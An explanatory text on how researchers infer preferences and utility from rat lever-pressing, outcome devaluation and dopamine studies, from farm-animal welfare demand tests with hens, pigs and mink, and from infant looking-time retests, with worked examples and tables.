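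All four changes are in the consistent direction, but that alone is weak evidence. Rat 2's old combination of sweet drinks would have used 88 per cent of its new budget of presses on strawberry, which took more presses for the same amount. Only a choice with even more strawberry would have contradicted its earlier one, so a rat that divided its presses at random would have passed nearly nine times in ten. The size of the shift is more informative. Without alcohol, both rats moved a large share of their presses to the drink that took fewer, which an animal that always split its presses in the same proportions would not do. With alcohol, rat 2 kept almost the same proportions as before.

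Pigeons passed a similar test of how much they would work. *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior* (Kagel and Battalio, 1980) describes four birds that pecked for access to food. The experimenters gave each bird half its usual earnings for free and halved its wage, so that it could still have its old combination of food and leisure. All four birds then worked less, as consistency requires. In further tests, the result held at every baseline wage except the highest, where the birds' behaviour was unstable or their preferences changed with experience.

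### How the budget changes demand

Van Wingerden and colleagues compared price changes with and without compensation in the same rats. When the budget stayed at 160, the rats bought 0.69 per cent less chocolate for each 1 per cent rise in its price relative to vanilla. When the researchers adjusted the budget to compensate, the rats bought only 0.28 per cent less. These figures are elasticities of demand, which welfare scientists also use to measure how much hens and mink want something. Without compensation, an elasticity reflects both an animal's willingness to substitute and the effect of being richer or poorer.

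The analysis included only six of the eight rats, because two often failed to spend their budgets. The difference between the budget conditions appeared about halfway through a session, well before the pokes ran out. Van Wingerden and colleagues suggest that the size of the budget changed the relative value of the two drinks. The rats' utility function need not have changed, however, because a rat with one fixed utility function over the whole session's drinks would also want a different mix from a larger budget, and these rats had two days to learn each new budget before the researchers counted their choices.

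A rat can buy less of a drink when its price falls and still be consistent. Suppose a rat needs 12 millilitres of liquid a day and has 15 lever presses to spend. Bitter quinine water takes 1 press per millilitre and root beer takes 2. The rat prefers root beer but has to drink enough, so it buys 9 millilitres of quinine water and 3 of root beer. If the price of quinine water halves, the rat can buy 6 millilitres of each, replacing some of the quinine water with root beer. Economists call a product whose consumption falls with its price in this way a Giffen good, and Kagel, Battalio and Green confirmed that one existed for some individual rats. In the example, cutting the budget to 10.5 presses after the price fell would remove the effect, since the rat could then get its 12 millilitres only by buying at least as much quinine water as before.

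The same choices can also seem to show opposite preferences, depending on what the experimenter counts. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (2025) describes rats choosing between alcohol and social contact. When each reward required one press, the rats chose alcohol about 80 per cent of the time. When alcohol required 24 presses, they chose the two rewards about equally often but made about 95 per cent of their presses for alcohol. Counting choices suggests that their preference for alcohol weakened, while counting presses suggests that it strengthened. Neither share measures utility by itself, because a rat with fixed tastes could produce both changes if it cut back on alcohol proportionally less than the press requirement rose.

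### Where the demand experiments broke down

Kagel and Battalio usually restored the original prices at the end of an experiment. If a rat's preferences are stable, its original pattern of consumption should return too. Often it returned only approximately. One rat that chose between root beer and Tom Collins mix, a sweet, nonalcoholic cocktail mixer, drank significantly different amounts of root beer in the two periods with identical prices. Kagel and Battalio suggest that habits formed between those periods had carried over, but they could not say which conditions would reliably produce this effect.

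When the experimenters sharply changed the relative prices of food and water, hungry and thirsty rats left some of their budgeted presses unused and lost a lot of weight, even though they could still have bought what they had bought before. This is a more serious problem for GARP. It assumes that more of each good is better, and the rats didn't behave that way. In *Demand curves for animal consumers*, Kagel, Battalio and colleagues classify essential goods as complements, meaning that a rise in the price of one also reduces consumption of the other. This makes sense for rats that need water with dry food, but it doesn't explain why they left presses unused.

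Kagel and Battalio were content to say that rats behave as if they optimise, whatever goes on inside them. They thought an experimenter could distinguish this from real calculation only by finding a prediction that holds for just one of the two, and they knew of no attempt to do so. Psychologists who also studied lever pressing soon had a test that came close to making this distinction.

### Pressing for food the rat no longer wants

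Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed this test, outcome devaluation, at the University of Cambridge around 1980. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then give it the food away from the lever and make it ill, usually with an injection of lithium chloride, until it refuses the food. Finally, they return the rat to the lever but deliver no food.

Experimenters must withhold the food during the test, because otherwise the rat could learn then that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without the food, the rat can reduce its pressing at once only by combining two facts it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it passes this test and habitual if it doesn't.

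Adams found that moderately trained rats pressed the lever less after the food was devalued, while heavily trained rats kept pressing. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, many later studies replicated this. If a heavily trained rat refuses the same food when offered it, its pressing is a poor guide to its preferences, even though an economist watching it press would infer that it wanted the food.

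Heavy training has a less reliable effect than textbook accounts suggest. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, experimenters tested rats after 50 sessions of pressing a lever for alcohol and again after at least 100. Before each test, they devalued the alcohol by letting the rats drink it. The rats pressed much less both times, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two tests. With more training, some rats became less sensitive to devaluation and others became more sensitive.

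*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats can also be insensitive to a food's value early in training. Rats that had eaten their fill of the food pressed less for it if they had trained for 16 sessions, but not if they had trained for only 2 or 8. Overtraining can't explain habits that appear this early. The simple sequence, in which an action starts as goal-directed and becomes a habit, is at best one of several routes.

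The disagreement may come partly from how the rats earned their rewards. In the experiment with short training, food became available after unpredictable intervals, so pressing faster earned little extra food. In the alcohol experiment, each press had a fixed chance of earning alcohol, so pressing faster earned more. A rat that keeps experiencing a close link between its pressing and the reward may be less likely to form a habit.

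How flexible rats appear also depends on how the experimenter devalues the food. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* compared two methods in rats that tended to approach and handle a lever whose appearance signalled food, although they didn't have to touch it to get the food. After extended training, these rats approached the lever less when they were full, but not when the food had been paired with illness.

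Researchers have also struggled to produce habits in people by overtraining them. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures, including attempts to repeat an earlier success in which some volunteers had practised for three days to earn M&Ms and Fritos. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (July 2026) argued that many supposed habits may actually be goal-directed, because a person whose desire for an outcome has been only partly removed still has a good reason to work for it. Their work concerns humans, but the same reasoning applies to a rat that has eaten a lot of pellets and still wants a few more. Continued pressing is evidence of habit only if the experimenter has checked that the rat no longer wants the food.

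### Stored and computed values

Computational accounts explain the two results of the devaluation test by proposing two ways of valuing an action. A model-free system stores a value for the action itself, built up from past rewards. A model-based system stores what the action leads to and computes its value when needed. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* simulates the test with food worth 1 before devaluation and −1 afterwards. Under model-free control, the stored value of pressing the lever is still near 1 when the test begins, so the simulated rat presses. Under model-based control, the rat works out that pressing leads to the food tray and then to food now worth −1, so it stops. As the title implies, the stored value is faster to use but less accurate than the computed one.

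The standard rule for learning stored values uses prediction errors. The error is *r* − *V*, where *r* is the reward the animal gets and *V* is the value it expected. The animal then changes *V* by some fraction of the error. Suppose *V* is 0.4, the reward is 1 and the fraction is 0.1. The error is 0.6, so *V* rises by 0.06 to 0.46. If no reward comes next time, the error is −0.46 and *V* falls to about 0.41.

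In the 1990s, Schultz and his colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this error. They fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a light reliably predicts the juice, they respond to the light instead, and their firing dips if the juice then fails to arrive. On this account, a large reward that the monkey fully expects should produce no burst of dopamine when it arrives, so the signal can't serve directly as the utility of the juice, though it could help the animal learn that utility.

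Two 2025 papers complicate the idea that dopamine carries one error about one value. Masset and colleagues reported in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* that dopamine neurons in mice discount delayed rewards at different rates, so two neurons could rank a small reward now and a larger one later in opposite orders. Greenstreet and colleagues found in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* that dopamine in one part of the mouse striatum, a region deep in the brain, reflected how unexpected an action was, not how much reward it brought. Such a signal could strengthen an action simply because the animal keeps repeating it, building a habit without storing any value.

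### A cue for salt

In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published a much harder test for stored values. Whenever a particular lever slid into the chamber, a rat received a squirt of water in its mouth that was about as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium and brought the lever back without any salt. The first time it reappeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it.

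Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt and almost never run short of sodium, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out, so these animals had no experience of salt tasting good. The lever's stored value could not have changed in time to explain their behaviour. Suppose it was −0.6 and salt was now worth 1 to the depleted rat. With the same learning fraction as before, the value would become positive only after the fifth taste of salt, but the rats changed their behaviour before the first.

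The rat must have remembered something about the salt itself, and its new bodily state must have changed the value of that memory. The body's need can't simply have amplified a stored value, as hunger might amplify the pull of a cue for food, because a value of −0.6 stays negative when multiplied by any positive number.

One way to get the change of sign is to define reward by what the body needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models a drive that grows as the body moves away from its ideal condition. In a simple version, reward is the reduction in that drive, so the same rule can give salt a positive or negative value depending on the rat's sodium level. Suppose the ideal level is 100 and a rat takes in 5 units. A rat that starts at 100 ends up 5 units too high, for a reward of −5. A rat that starts at 80 moves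 from 20 units below the ideal to 15, for a reward of 5.

*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neuron activity in rats fell below its resting level when the animals tasted salt in a normal state. After sodium depletion, salt produced peaks in activity even larger than those the researchers had earlier seen for sugar. The *r* in the learning rule therefore depends on the state of the body. However, the researchers recorded this activity while the rats tasted the salt, so it can't explain how the lever became attractive before any tasting.

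Berridge's explanation is that the rats' depleted state made the lever itself newly attractive. Model-based control, in which the rats would approach the lever because it meant salt and salt was now good, fits their behavior less well. Approaching the lever did not produce the salt, and an animal working out how to obtain salt would have had no reason to nibble a piece of metal.

### Wanting without liking

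Berridge calls this pull "wanting" and distinguishes it from "liking", the pleasure the reward gives. He puts both words in quotation marks because he means brain processes that need not be conscious. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to Dalbir Bindra, who proposed in the 1970s that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's attraction, and to Frederick Toates, who added in the 1980s that the strength of the attraction depends on bodily state. A cue for food should therefore attract a hungry animal much more than a full one.

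Researchers measure "liking" by facial reactions. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, and human newborns react in similar ways. In the 1990s, Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the striatum of rats. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube-feeding, but they licked their lips at sugar as much as normal rats did. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, makes a cue for sugar more attractive to rats, and mice with a mutation that raises their dopamine work harder for sweet rewards without showing more "liking" for them.

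These manipulations are the best evidence for the distinction between wanting and liking, because they change approach without changing facial reactions. The salt experiment is weaker evidence, since sodium depletion makes rats both want and like salt more. But the rats pursued the lever before they had tasted salt in the depleted state, so their attraction to the cue did not depend on any remembered pleasure. The facial measure applies only to tastes and can't be used to tell how much a rat likes warmth or company.

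### Which of these is utility

The rats' choices between root beer and flavoured sugar water fit a single scale fairly well, but that doesn't show which of these systems produced them. In the budget experiments, each change in how much of each drink a press earned lasted for days or weeks, which is long enough for stored values to update. A rat with either kind of control could therefore have shifted its presses towards the drink that gave more per press.

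The best candidate for utility inside the rat is the value computed from an expected outcome and the rat's present state. Like a utility function, it applies to outcomes, so it changes as soon as an outcome becomes worthless. It rises and falls with bodily need, but it can still be stable in a useful sense if the rule that turns need into value stays fixed. The stored value of an action is more like a record of past utility, and an animal or machine learning agent that acts on it can keep pursuing something it no longer has any use for. "Liking" is close to the pleasure that early utilitarians had in mind, but the rats without dopamine still had it and chose nothing. "Wanting" does motivate the animal, but a drug can strengthen it without making the reward any better.

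A rat doesn't always act on the computed value, and an observer can't tell from its choices alone when it does. An experimenter could test this by combining Kagel and Battalio's method with Adams and Dickinson's. After a rat has settled on a mix of root beer and Collins mix, the experimenter could make it ill after it drinks root beer elsewhere, then give it its usual number of presses with both drinks withheld. If the rat immediately shifted its presses to the Collins mix lever, the choices that had looked like utility maximisation would have depended on what root beer was worth to it. If it kept dividing its presses as before, those choices would have depended on what pressing had brought in the past.

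## How much hens and mink want something

Economists tested rats to find out whether a theory of demand applied to animals. Animal welfare scientists have used much the same methods to find out what farm animals lack. In 1965 a British parliamentary committee on intensive farming criticised the fine "chicken wire" floors of hens' cages and recommended a heavier mesh. *Preference and Motivation Testing* (Fraser and Matthews, 1997) reports that when researchers let hens choose, the birds had no strong preferences but on the whole favoured the chicken wire.

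### Hens and cages

Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, tested hens' preferences for whole environments. In one experiment, hens moved freely for 12 hours between a battery cage and a larger pen with wood shavings on the floor, and showed no preference. In another, hens in a T-shaped maze could turn one way for five minutes in a battery cage or the other way for five minutes in an outdoor run. They clearly preferred the run, although hens that had lived in cages tended to choose the cage at first. A few minutes in the run were enough to change that.

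Dawkins suggested that the hens in the first experiment may not have regarded the pen as very different from the cage. Time spent in a place is also an ambiguous measure, because a hen that prefers the pen may still visit the cage to check what is there.

Later experiments tested one preference against another. Hens preferred large cages to small ones and grass floors to wire, but Dawkins (1978), in *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, found that they chose a small cage with grass over a larger one with wire. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, reported that they even entered cages where they could hardly turn around to reach litter, the loose material in which hens scratch and dust-bathe.

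A choice test alone gives little idea of how badly a hen wants litter. Fraser and Matthews explain that the test compares options using the same animal at almost the same time and place, which removes so much other variation that even a slight preference can be statistically significant. To measure the strength of the hens' desire for litter, Dawkins gave them a choice between a cage with litter and a cage with food after 0, 3 or 12 hours without eating. They wanted litter about as much as they wanted food after three hours without eating.

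### Charging for access

Researchers can also measure the strength of a preference by making the animal work. In a 1994 experiment by Matthews and Ladewig, pigs pressed a plate with their noses for food or for contact with another pig. As the number of presses required for food rose from 1 to 30, the pigs pressed more, and so got a fairly constant amount. They didn't do the same for company. However, Patterson-Kane, Pittman and Pajor (2008) note in *Operant animal welfare* that the contact was brief and through a small opening, so the test probably underestimated how much pigs want company.

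Such experiments yield several measures of demand. The reservation price is the most effort an animal makes to get a resource. Elasticity is close to zero if the animal keeps taking the same amount as the required effort rises. Total expenditure is the effort required each time multiplied by the number of times the animal gets the resource, added up over the experiment.

These measures can rank the same resources differently. Suppose a hen has to push a door to open it, and the number of pushes needed is different on each of three days.

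| Pushes per visit | Visits to nest | Pushes for nest | Visits to litter | Pushes for litter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 25 | 30 |

The hen will push up to 4 times for the nest but no more than 2 times for litter. When the required number of pushes doubles from 1 to 2, her visits to the nest don't change, so the elasticity is 0. Her visits to the litter fall to a quarter, an elasticity of −2 on the logarithmic scale that researchers use. The nest ranks first on both measures, but she makes more than four times as many pushes for litter.

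A hen that lays one egg a day may have no use for a second visit to the nest, so her total number of pushes partly reflects how often she needs something. The total also depends on how many pushes the experimenter required per visit. If the experiment had continued to 8 and 16 pushes per visit, and the hen had still visited the nest once a day, her total for the nest would have been 31, just above the total for litter.

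### Seven compartments for mink

*Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, 2001) used these three measures and a fourth, consumer surplus, calculated from the area under the demand curve. Farmed mink live in small wire cages with a nest box. Wild mink patrol territories several kilometres long and dive for some of their prey.

The researchers housed eight male and eight female farm-raised mink individually, each in a standard farm cage connected to seven compartments. One compartment gave access to a pool with water 20 centimetres deep, and another had a platform at the top of a two-metre vertical tunnel. Four others held, respectively, a nest of hay, objects that changed daily (such as traffic cones), toys such as tennis balls, and a plastic tunnel. The last was left empty to measure how much the mink valued extra space. Over six weeks, the researchers varied the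 weight on the entrance doors from nothing to more than a kilogram, keeping each weight for seven days.

The pool came first on all four measures, which makes the result more convincing because the measures can easily give different rankings. The margin was fairly small, though. Science News' *Consumer survey* reports that the mink pushed 17 per cent more weight in total to reach the pool than to reach the hay, their second choice.

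### What a stress hormone adds

Mink could rank the pool first without suffering when they lose it. Mason and colleagues therefore blocked access to the pool, the hay, the empty compartment and food, each for 24 hours, and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the urine of 14 mink. Cortisol rose by 34 per cent when the mink lost the pool and by 50 per cent when they lost food. It did not increase when they lost the hay or the empty compartment.

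The mink had pushed nearly as much weight for the hay as for the pool, but losing the pool produced a stress response, a rise in cortisol, and losing the hay did not. This difference could not have been learned from their choices. The researchers describe the response as indistinguishable from the one to losing food, but with 14 animals they could easily have missed a real difference. Cortisol is also involved in metabolism, and it rose most in the mink whose activity increased most when they lost the pool, so the rise may partly reflect exertion.

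Later studies had mixed results, according to *To swim or not to swim*, a 2008 review by Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, including Cooper from the original study. Korhonen and colleagues also found that stress hormones rose after access to water was blocked, peaking in the second week and then declining. When Warburton and Mason blocked access to a pool, the mink scrabbled to get in but showed no significant hormone response.

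Vinke and colleagues suggest that mink that like to drink from the pool may drink less when they lose access to it, and drinking less can itself raise cortisol. They also suggest that a blocked door may be stressful whatever is behind it. The 2001 results are some evidence against the second explanation, because blocking the doors to the hay and to the empty compartment did not raise cortisol.

The review concludes that most mink will work hard for swimming water, and that losing it can cause short-term stress in those that have had it. Mink that have never had it do not consistently show more stereotypic behaviour (repetitive actions such as pacing). The review therefore describes swimming as an incentive that creates its own motivation, and probably not an innate need. In one study, 14 of 40 mink never entered the water, and in another, the number of swims in 24 hours ranged from 0 to 177.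 Because individuals vary so much, an average ranking that puts the pool first may be badly wrong for some mink.

### Results that change with the test

Preferences depend on how researchers measure them, and the mink's experience is one example of this general problem. Sows familiar with concrete floors strongly preferred them to metal and plastic at first, but the preference faded over several weeks as the sows got used to the alternatives. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving animals time with every option before the test, but this may also create a desire the animals would not otherwise have had.

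Session length also affects how strong a preference appears. Dawkins gave hens 2, 4 or 8 hours a day with food in one cage and litter in another. They spent considerable time in the litter when they had 8 hours, but cut back on it to feed when they had only 2. As with the rats' budgets, the hens' utility function need not have changed, but a researcher who tested only short sessions might conclude that litter hardly mattered to them.

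Hens generally do little work for litter unless they can see it while working. This resembles the cue-triggered "wanting" that Berridge found in rats, and it leaves open whether a hen misses litter when none is in sight. Warburton and Mason tested whether mink's motivation also depends on seeing a resource, by hiding resources from view where the mink chose between them. The mink's motivation for toys declined, while their motivation for the pool apparently changed little. Only six mink took part in each condition, so this is tentative evidence that the desire to swim does not depend on seeing water.

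The task can also affect the ranking. Lagadic and Faure (1987), in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, found that hens gave litter a lower priority than more space, the opposite of Dawkins's result. Their hens had to peck a key to enlarge the cage, whereas Dawkins's hens walked into the cage they chose. Hens naturally peck to get food, but not to get space. Fraser and Matthews recommend repeating experiments with different methods to find out whether a preference holds when the task changes.

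An animal that does not work for something may still want it. *The impact of providing hiding spaces to farmed animals* describes dairy cows that did not push a door to reach a secluded place for calving. The researchers suggested that the cows could not perform the learned task while seeking seclusion. Comparing this with how hard cows work for food would not solve the problem, because a cow might push the door for food on an ordinary day but be unable to push it while calving.

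### Harmful choices and poor options

An animal may reliably prefer something that is bad for it. Ian Duncan gives the example of a trap-nest, which a hen enters to lay an egg and cannot leave until someone releases her, perhaps hours later. Her repeated use of it does not show that she thinks the nest is worth the confinement, since she may respond only to the nest in front of her. Fish swim away from water polluted with copper but generally do not avoid phenol, even at levels that kill them. Fraser and Matthews advise researchers to offer the kinds of choices that the species probably evolved to make and that the animal makes in its normal life.

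This advice doesn't help if all the options are poor. Franks (2019), in *What do animals want*, argues that researchers' unstated assumptions influence which options they offer, such as when they consider only changes that would fit existing housing. The hens' preference for chicken wire over heavier mesh doesn't show that wire was a good floor. Adding better options can expose this problem, but no choice test can show that the best option is good enough.

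Independent evidence helps with both objections. *Welfare-improving enrichments greatly reduce hens' startle responses* recorded for 60 days how hens divided their time between a large, varied pen and a copy of a plain one, adjusting for the difference in size. It also compared hens from enriched and plain housing on separate measures of welfare. Hens from enriched housing startled much less, which is evidence of a benefit that does not depend on the hens' choices. Their judgement bias, meaning whether they treat ambiguous signals as good or bad, differed little.

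### How the animal decides

Most choice tests assume independence of irrelevant alternatives. Bateson (2004), in *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests*, traces this to the assumptions that animals value each option independently of the alternatives and that they choose each option in proportion to its value (Luce's choice axiom).

Bateson uses two options that differ in two qualities to show how the first assumption could fail. Suppose the options are beddings that differ in comfort and freedom from dust. One scores 40 for comfort and 20 for freedom from dust, and the other scores 20 and 40. An animal will value them equally if it adds up the scores, and also if it ranks them on each quality and adds up the ranks. Then a third bedding becomes available that scores 30 and 10. The first bedding still ranks first for comfort and second for freedom from dust. The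 second still ranks first for freedom from dust but falls to third for comfort. An animal that adds up ranks will now prefer the first bedding to the second, though neither has changed.

An animal would violate Luce's axiom if it took its favourite on 60 per cent of trials and the leftmost option on the other 40 per cent. With two options in random positions, it would choose the favourite 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, a ratio of 4 to 1. With three, it would choose the favourite about 73 per cent of the time and each of the others about 13 per cent, a ratio of 5.5 to 1. The preference would seem stronger only because some of the choices made by position had gone to the third option.

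A violation of regularity is a good reason to distrust a ranking, but it does not identify the mechanism behind it. Bateson recommends testing for such violations, which she thinks only a comparative mechanism can produce. But hunger produced apparent violations in starlings, and a model of slime moulds produces them even though each food's quality is fixed.

She also points out that a resource's value may depend on what else the animal can use with it or instead of it. Toys might be worth more to a mink without a pool, if both are ways to play. The platform might be worth less without one, because the mink tended to dry off there after swimming. So the 2001 ranking might hold only for mink that have all seven compartments. Hansen and Jensen later tested mink with a pool and a running wheel and found that having both did not change demand for either. The two had similar elasticities, so other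 resources could match the pool, even though it ranked first in 2001.

### Checking the quality of a ranking

*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) recommends testing options in pairs, partly to limit the influence of other options, and combining the results into one scale. The method assigns each option a "worth", and the worths add up to 1. For 11 mice choosing among five drinks, the worths were 0.52 for almond milk, 0.30 for apple juice, 0.15 for water, 0.02 for dilute hydrochloric acid and 0.01 for quinine. Under the model behind these numbers, a mouse prefers almond milk to apple juice with probability 0.52/(0.52 + 0.30), or 63 per cent.

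The researchers propose two checks on such a scale. The intransitivity ratio is the percentage of three-option sets in which an individual's preferences are intransitive. The consensus error measures disagreement between individuals, from 0 when they all agree to 100 per cent when they split evenly on every pair. For the five drinks above, the intransitivity ratio was 0 and the consensus error 16 per cent. When the same mice had earlier chosen among water, two weak sugar solutions, a salt solution and dilute acid, the figures were 32 and 85 per cent. Random choices would make 25 per cent of the sets intransitive, so the mice's choices among these more similar drinks were no more transitive than chance.

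The researchers also applied a stricter definition of preference, which required a mouse to make more than 65 per cent of its drinking visits to one of the two drinks. This raised the ratio for the similar drinks to 55 per cent. With five options and no ties, at most half of the sets of three can be cyclic, so the 55 per cent must include sets with ties. A high ratio may therefore reflect indifference as well as circular preferences.

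A high intransitivity ratio is a useful warning against relying on a ranking, because it suggests that the animal hardly distinguishes the options. A low ratio is weaker evidence of a ranking's quality, because almost any mouse will rank drinks consistently if they range from almond milk to quinine. The worth scale also assumes Luce's axiom, and tests that offer only two options at a time cannot show whether the axiom holds for larger sets.

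The researchers also simulate some comparisons to reduce the number of tests. One version of this method discards simulated results with too many intransitive choices. A consistent ranking from that version isn't evidence that the animals' preferences are transitive, because the method is based on the assumption that they mostly are.

### Whether welfare needs a full ranking

Patterson-Kane and colleagues report that hens worked as hard for a nest box as they did for food after 20 hours without eating. Hens have also squeezed through narrow gaps and pushed weighted doors to reach nests. These results are good evidence that nests matter to hens, because the preference is strong, appears in several tasks and matches the desire for something as important as food. A farmer deciding whether to provide nest boxes does not also need to know how hens rank nests against perches, company and light.

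The preference can also depend on circumstances, as long as it does so predictably. Pigs like straw for foraging but are fairly indifferent to it while using a feeder. When resting, they prefer straw in cool surroundings and avoid it in warm ones. Sows want it much more just before giving birth, when they normally build nests. No single ranking of straw and bare concrete fits all these situations, but a sow's repeated preference for straw before birth is a good reason to provide it then.

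A broader ranking matters more when a farmer can afford only some of the things an animal wants. The farmer then needs to know how strongly the animal prefers each one, and whether that changes when it has the others. Farmers do face a choice between litter and more space for hens, and the experiments by Dawkins and by Lagadic and Faure suggest opposite answers.

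## Whether a preference measured in infants repeats

Hens and mink can work for a resource day after day, but babies tire quickly, can't follow instructions and may start crying halfway through a test. Researchers therefore often get only a few minutes of behaviour, or a single choice, from each baby. They can pool results from many babies to learn what infants prefer as a group, but they have to test the same baby again to learn whether its preference lasts.

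### Looking, sucking, reaching and making faces

The most common measure is how long a baby looks at something. Researchers can also use it to study sounds, by playing a recording while the baby looks at something uninformative, such as a checkerboard. *Quantifying Sources of Variability in Infancy Research Using the Infant-Directed-Speech Preference* (ManyBabies Consortium, 2020) compared three versions of this method. In central fixation, an observer watches the baby on video and times each look at a single screen. In eye tracking, a device times the looks automatically. In the head-turn procedure, a light flashes to the left or right, and the observer times how long the baby keeps its head turned towards it.

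A baby may listen longer to a sound because it likes the sound, or because the sound is new, familiar or surprising. Babies favour familiar things in some experiments and new things in others, depending partly on their age. Researchers also interpret longer listening differently from one experiment to the next. When babies listen longer to a mother's baby talk, researchers usually conclude that they prefer it, but when babies listen longer to syllables that break a pattern they have just heard, researchers conclude that they learned the pattern, not that they prefer syllables that break it.

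Sucking can be measured from birth. In 1980, Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer let newborns control which of two voices they heard by changing the timing of their sucks on a dummy. The babies turned on their mother's voice more often than another woman's. This is better evidence of preference than looking time because the babies had to act to get the voice, though they may have wanted it only because it was familiar. In simpler experiments, where a baby sucks harder while a sound plays, the sound may merely have excited the baby.

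Older babies can show a preference by reaching for one of two objects, but a baby may also habitually reach to one side, grab the brighter object or respond to a parent's movements. *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* describes a more demanding test, in which babies had to leave a parent's lap, crawl or walk to one of two boxes and search inside it for a toy. A choice that takes this much effort is less likely to be idle, but a habit of choosing one side could still affect it.

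Newborns' faces react to sweet and bitter tastes much as rats' do. In the 1970s, Jacob Steiner found similar expressions in babies born without a working cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain. The expressions may therefore be reflexes, and by themselves are weak evidence that a baby would choose one taste over another.

### Baby talk on two visits

In many cultures, adults speak to babies in shorter phrases and at a higher, more varied pitch. The ManyBabies Consortium tested whether babies prefer this infant-directed speech to speech addressed to adults, using the same recordings in 67 laboratories. As a group, the babies preferred it with an effect size of 0.35, meaning that the average preference was about a third as large as the typical variation in the scores. This is clearly above zero but roughly half the 0.67 that an earlier review had calculated from published studies.

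Schreiner, Zettersten and colleagues (2024), in *Limited evidence of test-retest reliability in infant-directed speech preference*, retested 158 of the project's 2,329 babies after an average of 10 days (range 1 to 49). As a group, the babies again preferred infant-directed speech. On the first visit, they listened to it for an average of 8.8 seconds per trial, compared with 7.7 seconds for speech to adults. On the second, the averages were 7.8 and 7.0 seconds.

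A baby's preference on the first visit hardly predicted its preference on the second. The correlation was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.25. On the first visit, 68 per cent of the babies preferred infant-directed speech, and on the second, 63 per cent did. If the two visits were unrelated, we would expect about 45 per cent of the babies to switch preference, and about 42 per cent did.

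Other parts of the babies' behaviour did repeat. Babies who looked for a long time overall on the first visit tended to do so on the second, with a correlation of 0.45. The number of usable trials a baby completed was also correlated across visits, at 0.58. A preference score is the difference between two looking times, so it removes a baby's stable tendency to look for a long time but keeps the random variation in both times.

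### How a group effect can repeat when individual scores don't

Suppose four babies each visit a laboratory twice. The table shows how many more seconds each baby listens to infant-directed speech than to adult-directed speech.

| Baby | First visit | Second visit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.5 |

On both visits, the average is 1.5 seconds and three of the four babies prefer infant-directed speech, so the group result repeats. But the correlation between the babies' scores on the two visits is zero. Every baby might have the same stable preference of 1.5 seconds, with random error accounting for all the variation. The scores would also fit if each baby's preference had really changed between visits.

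A second example shows how far measurement error could explain the results that Schreiner and colleagues found. Suppose babies' true preferences never change and average 1 second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Almost 98 per cent of babies then truly prefer infant-directed speech. Now suppose each visit adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The expected correlation between visits is the share of the variance that comes from true differences between babies:

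0.5² / (0.5² + 2²) = 0.25 / 4.25 ≈ 0.06

If nearly every baby had a stable preference for infant-directed speech, about 69 per cent would appear to prefer it on each visit, and about 42 per cent would appear to switch between visits. The real figures are close to these, so the retest is compatible with stable preferences, but also with preferences that change from week to week.

Comparing the odd and even trials within each visit would help separate these explanations. If a baby's scores on odd and even trials agreed well but its scores on different visits did not, its preference probably changed between visits. If its odd and even scores also disagreed, the measure would be too noisy to show whether the preference had changed.

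Averaging over more trials should reduce the error, and Schreiner and colleagues found some sign of this. Their main analysis included any baby with at least one usable trial of each kind on each visit. They then applied stricter inclusion rules.

| Usable trials of each kind required per visit | Babies remaining | Correlation between visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 154 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 145 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.22 |
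| 8 | 24 | 0.34 |

Only the correlation of 0.22 was statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The stricter rules also select unusually attentive babies, whose preferences may be easier to measure or more stable. The improvement is therefore only tentative evidence that noise is part of the problem.

Both visits used the same recordings, with their order reversed within each trial, so babies who had listened longest on the first visit were the most likely to recognise them on the second. This could have raised or lowered the correlation between visits.

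A method can produce a strong group effect and still measure individuals poorly. The head-turn procedure gave the largest group preference in the original project, but its retest correlation was only 0.13 and not significant. Schreiner and colleagues point out that infant experiments are usually designed to maximise the difference between conditions while minimising differences between babies. If every baby responds alike, a retest has no individual differences to detect.

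### Retests with words and patterns

Earlier retests had also found poor reliability. *Test–Retest Reliability in Infant Speech Perception Tasks* (Cristia, Seidl and colleagues, 2016) combined 12 experiments from three laboratories, with 409 pairs of observations taken up to 18 days apart. In most of the experiments, researchers played one sound until a baby lost interest, then measured whether its attention recovered when the sound changed. The others tested whether babies recognised words or preferred well-formed phrases. Reliability varied widely between experiments, and Schreiner and colleagues give the combined correlation as 0.07.

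One of the experiments that inspired this work found a correlation above 0.65, but it retested only ten babies. With so few, a correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.9.

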